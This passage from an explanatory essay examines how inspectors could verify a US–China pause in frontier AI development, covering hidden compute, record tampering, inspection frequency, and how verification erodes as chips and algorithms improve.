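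Inspectors would first have to find the computers. Katzke and Futerman think a large project would be hard to hide because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. But many Chinese labs rent computing power abroad, so inspections inside China and the United States would miss some of the computers they use. Other countries hosting those computers would have to let inspectors in as well.

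The inspectors would then have to find out what the computers were doing, which satellites can't show. They would have to examine records inside the building and be confident that the operator hadn't altered them. For a waiting period like Amodei's, they would also need to know which models a lab's researchers were using and for what.

Inspections would have to cover unreleased models too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they release a product. The longer cheating goes undetected, the larger the lead a cheater can build. If America paused with a four-month lead while China secretly continued at full speed, China could overtake it between inspections held every six months. Monthly inspections would limit the loss to about a quarter of the lead, provided that they detected the secret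 work.

Even good inspections would become less reliable over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without huge data centres. An agreement based on counting large sites might therefore work for some years and then need replacing.

Abraham and colleagues describe proposals for an international body that would have real-time access to the most advanced models and could penalise cheating. American labs would probably resist this, because an inspector who can study a model closely may also learn how to copy it. Chinese labs would have the same worry about their own methods.
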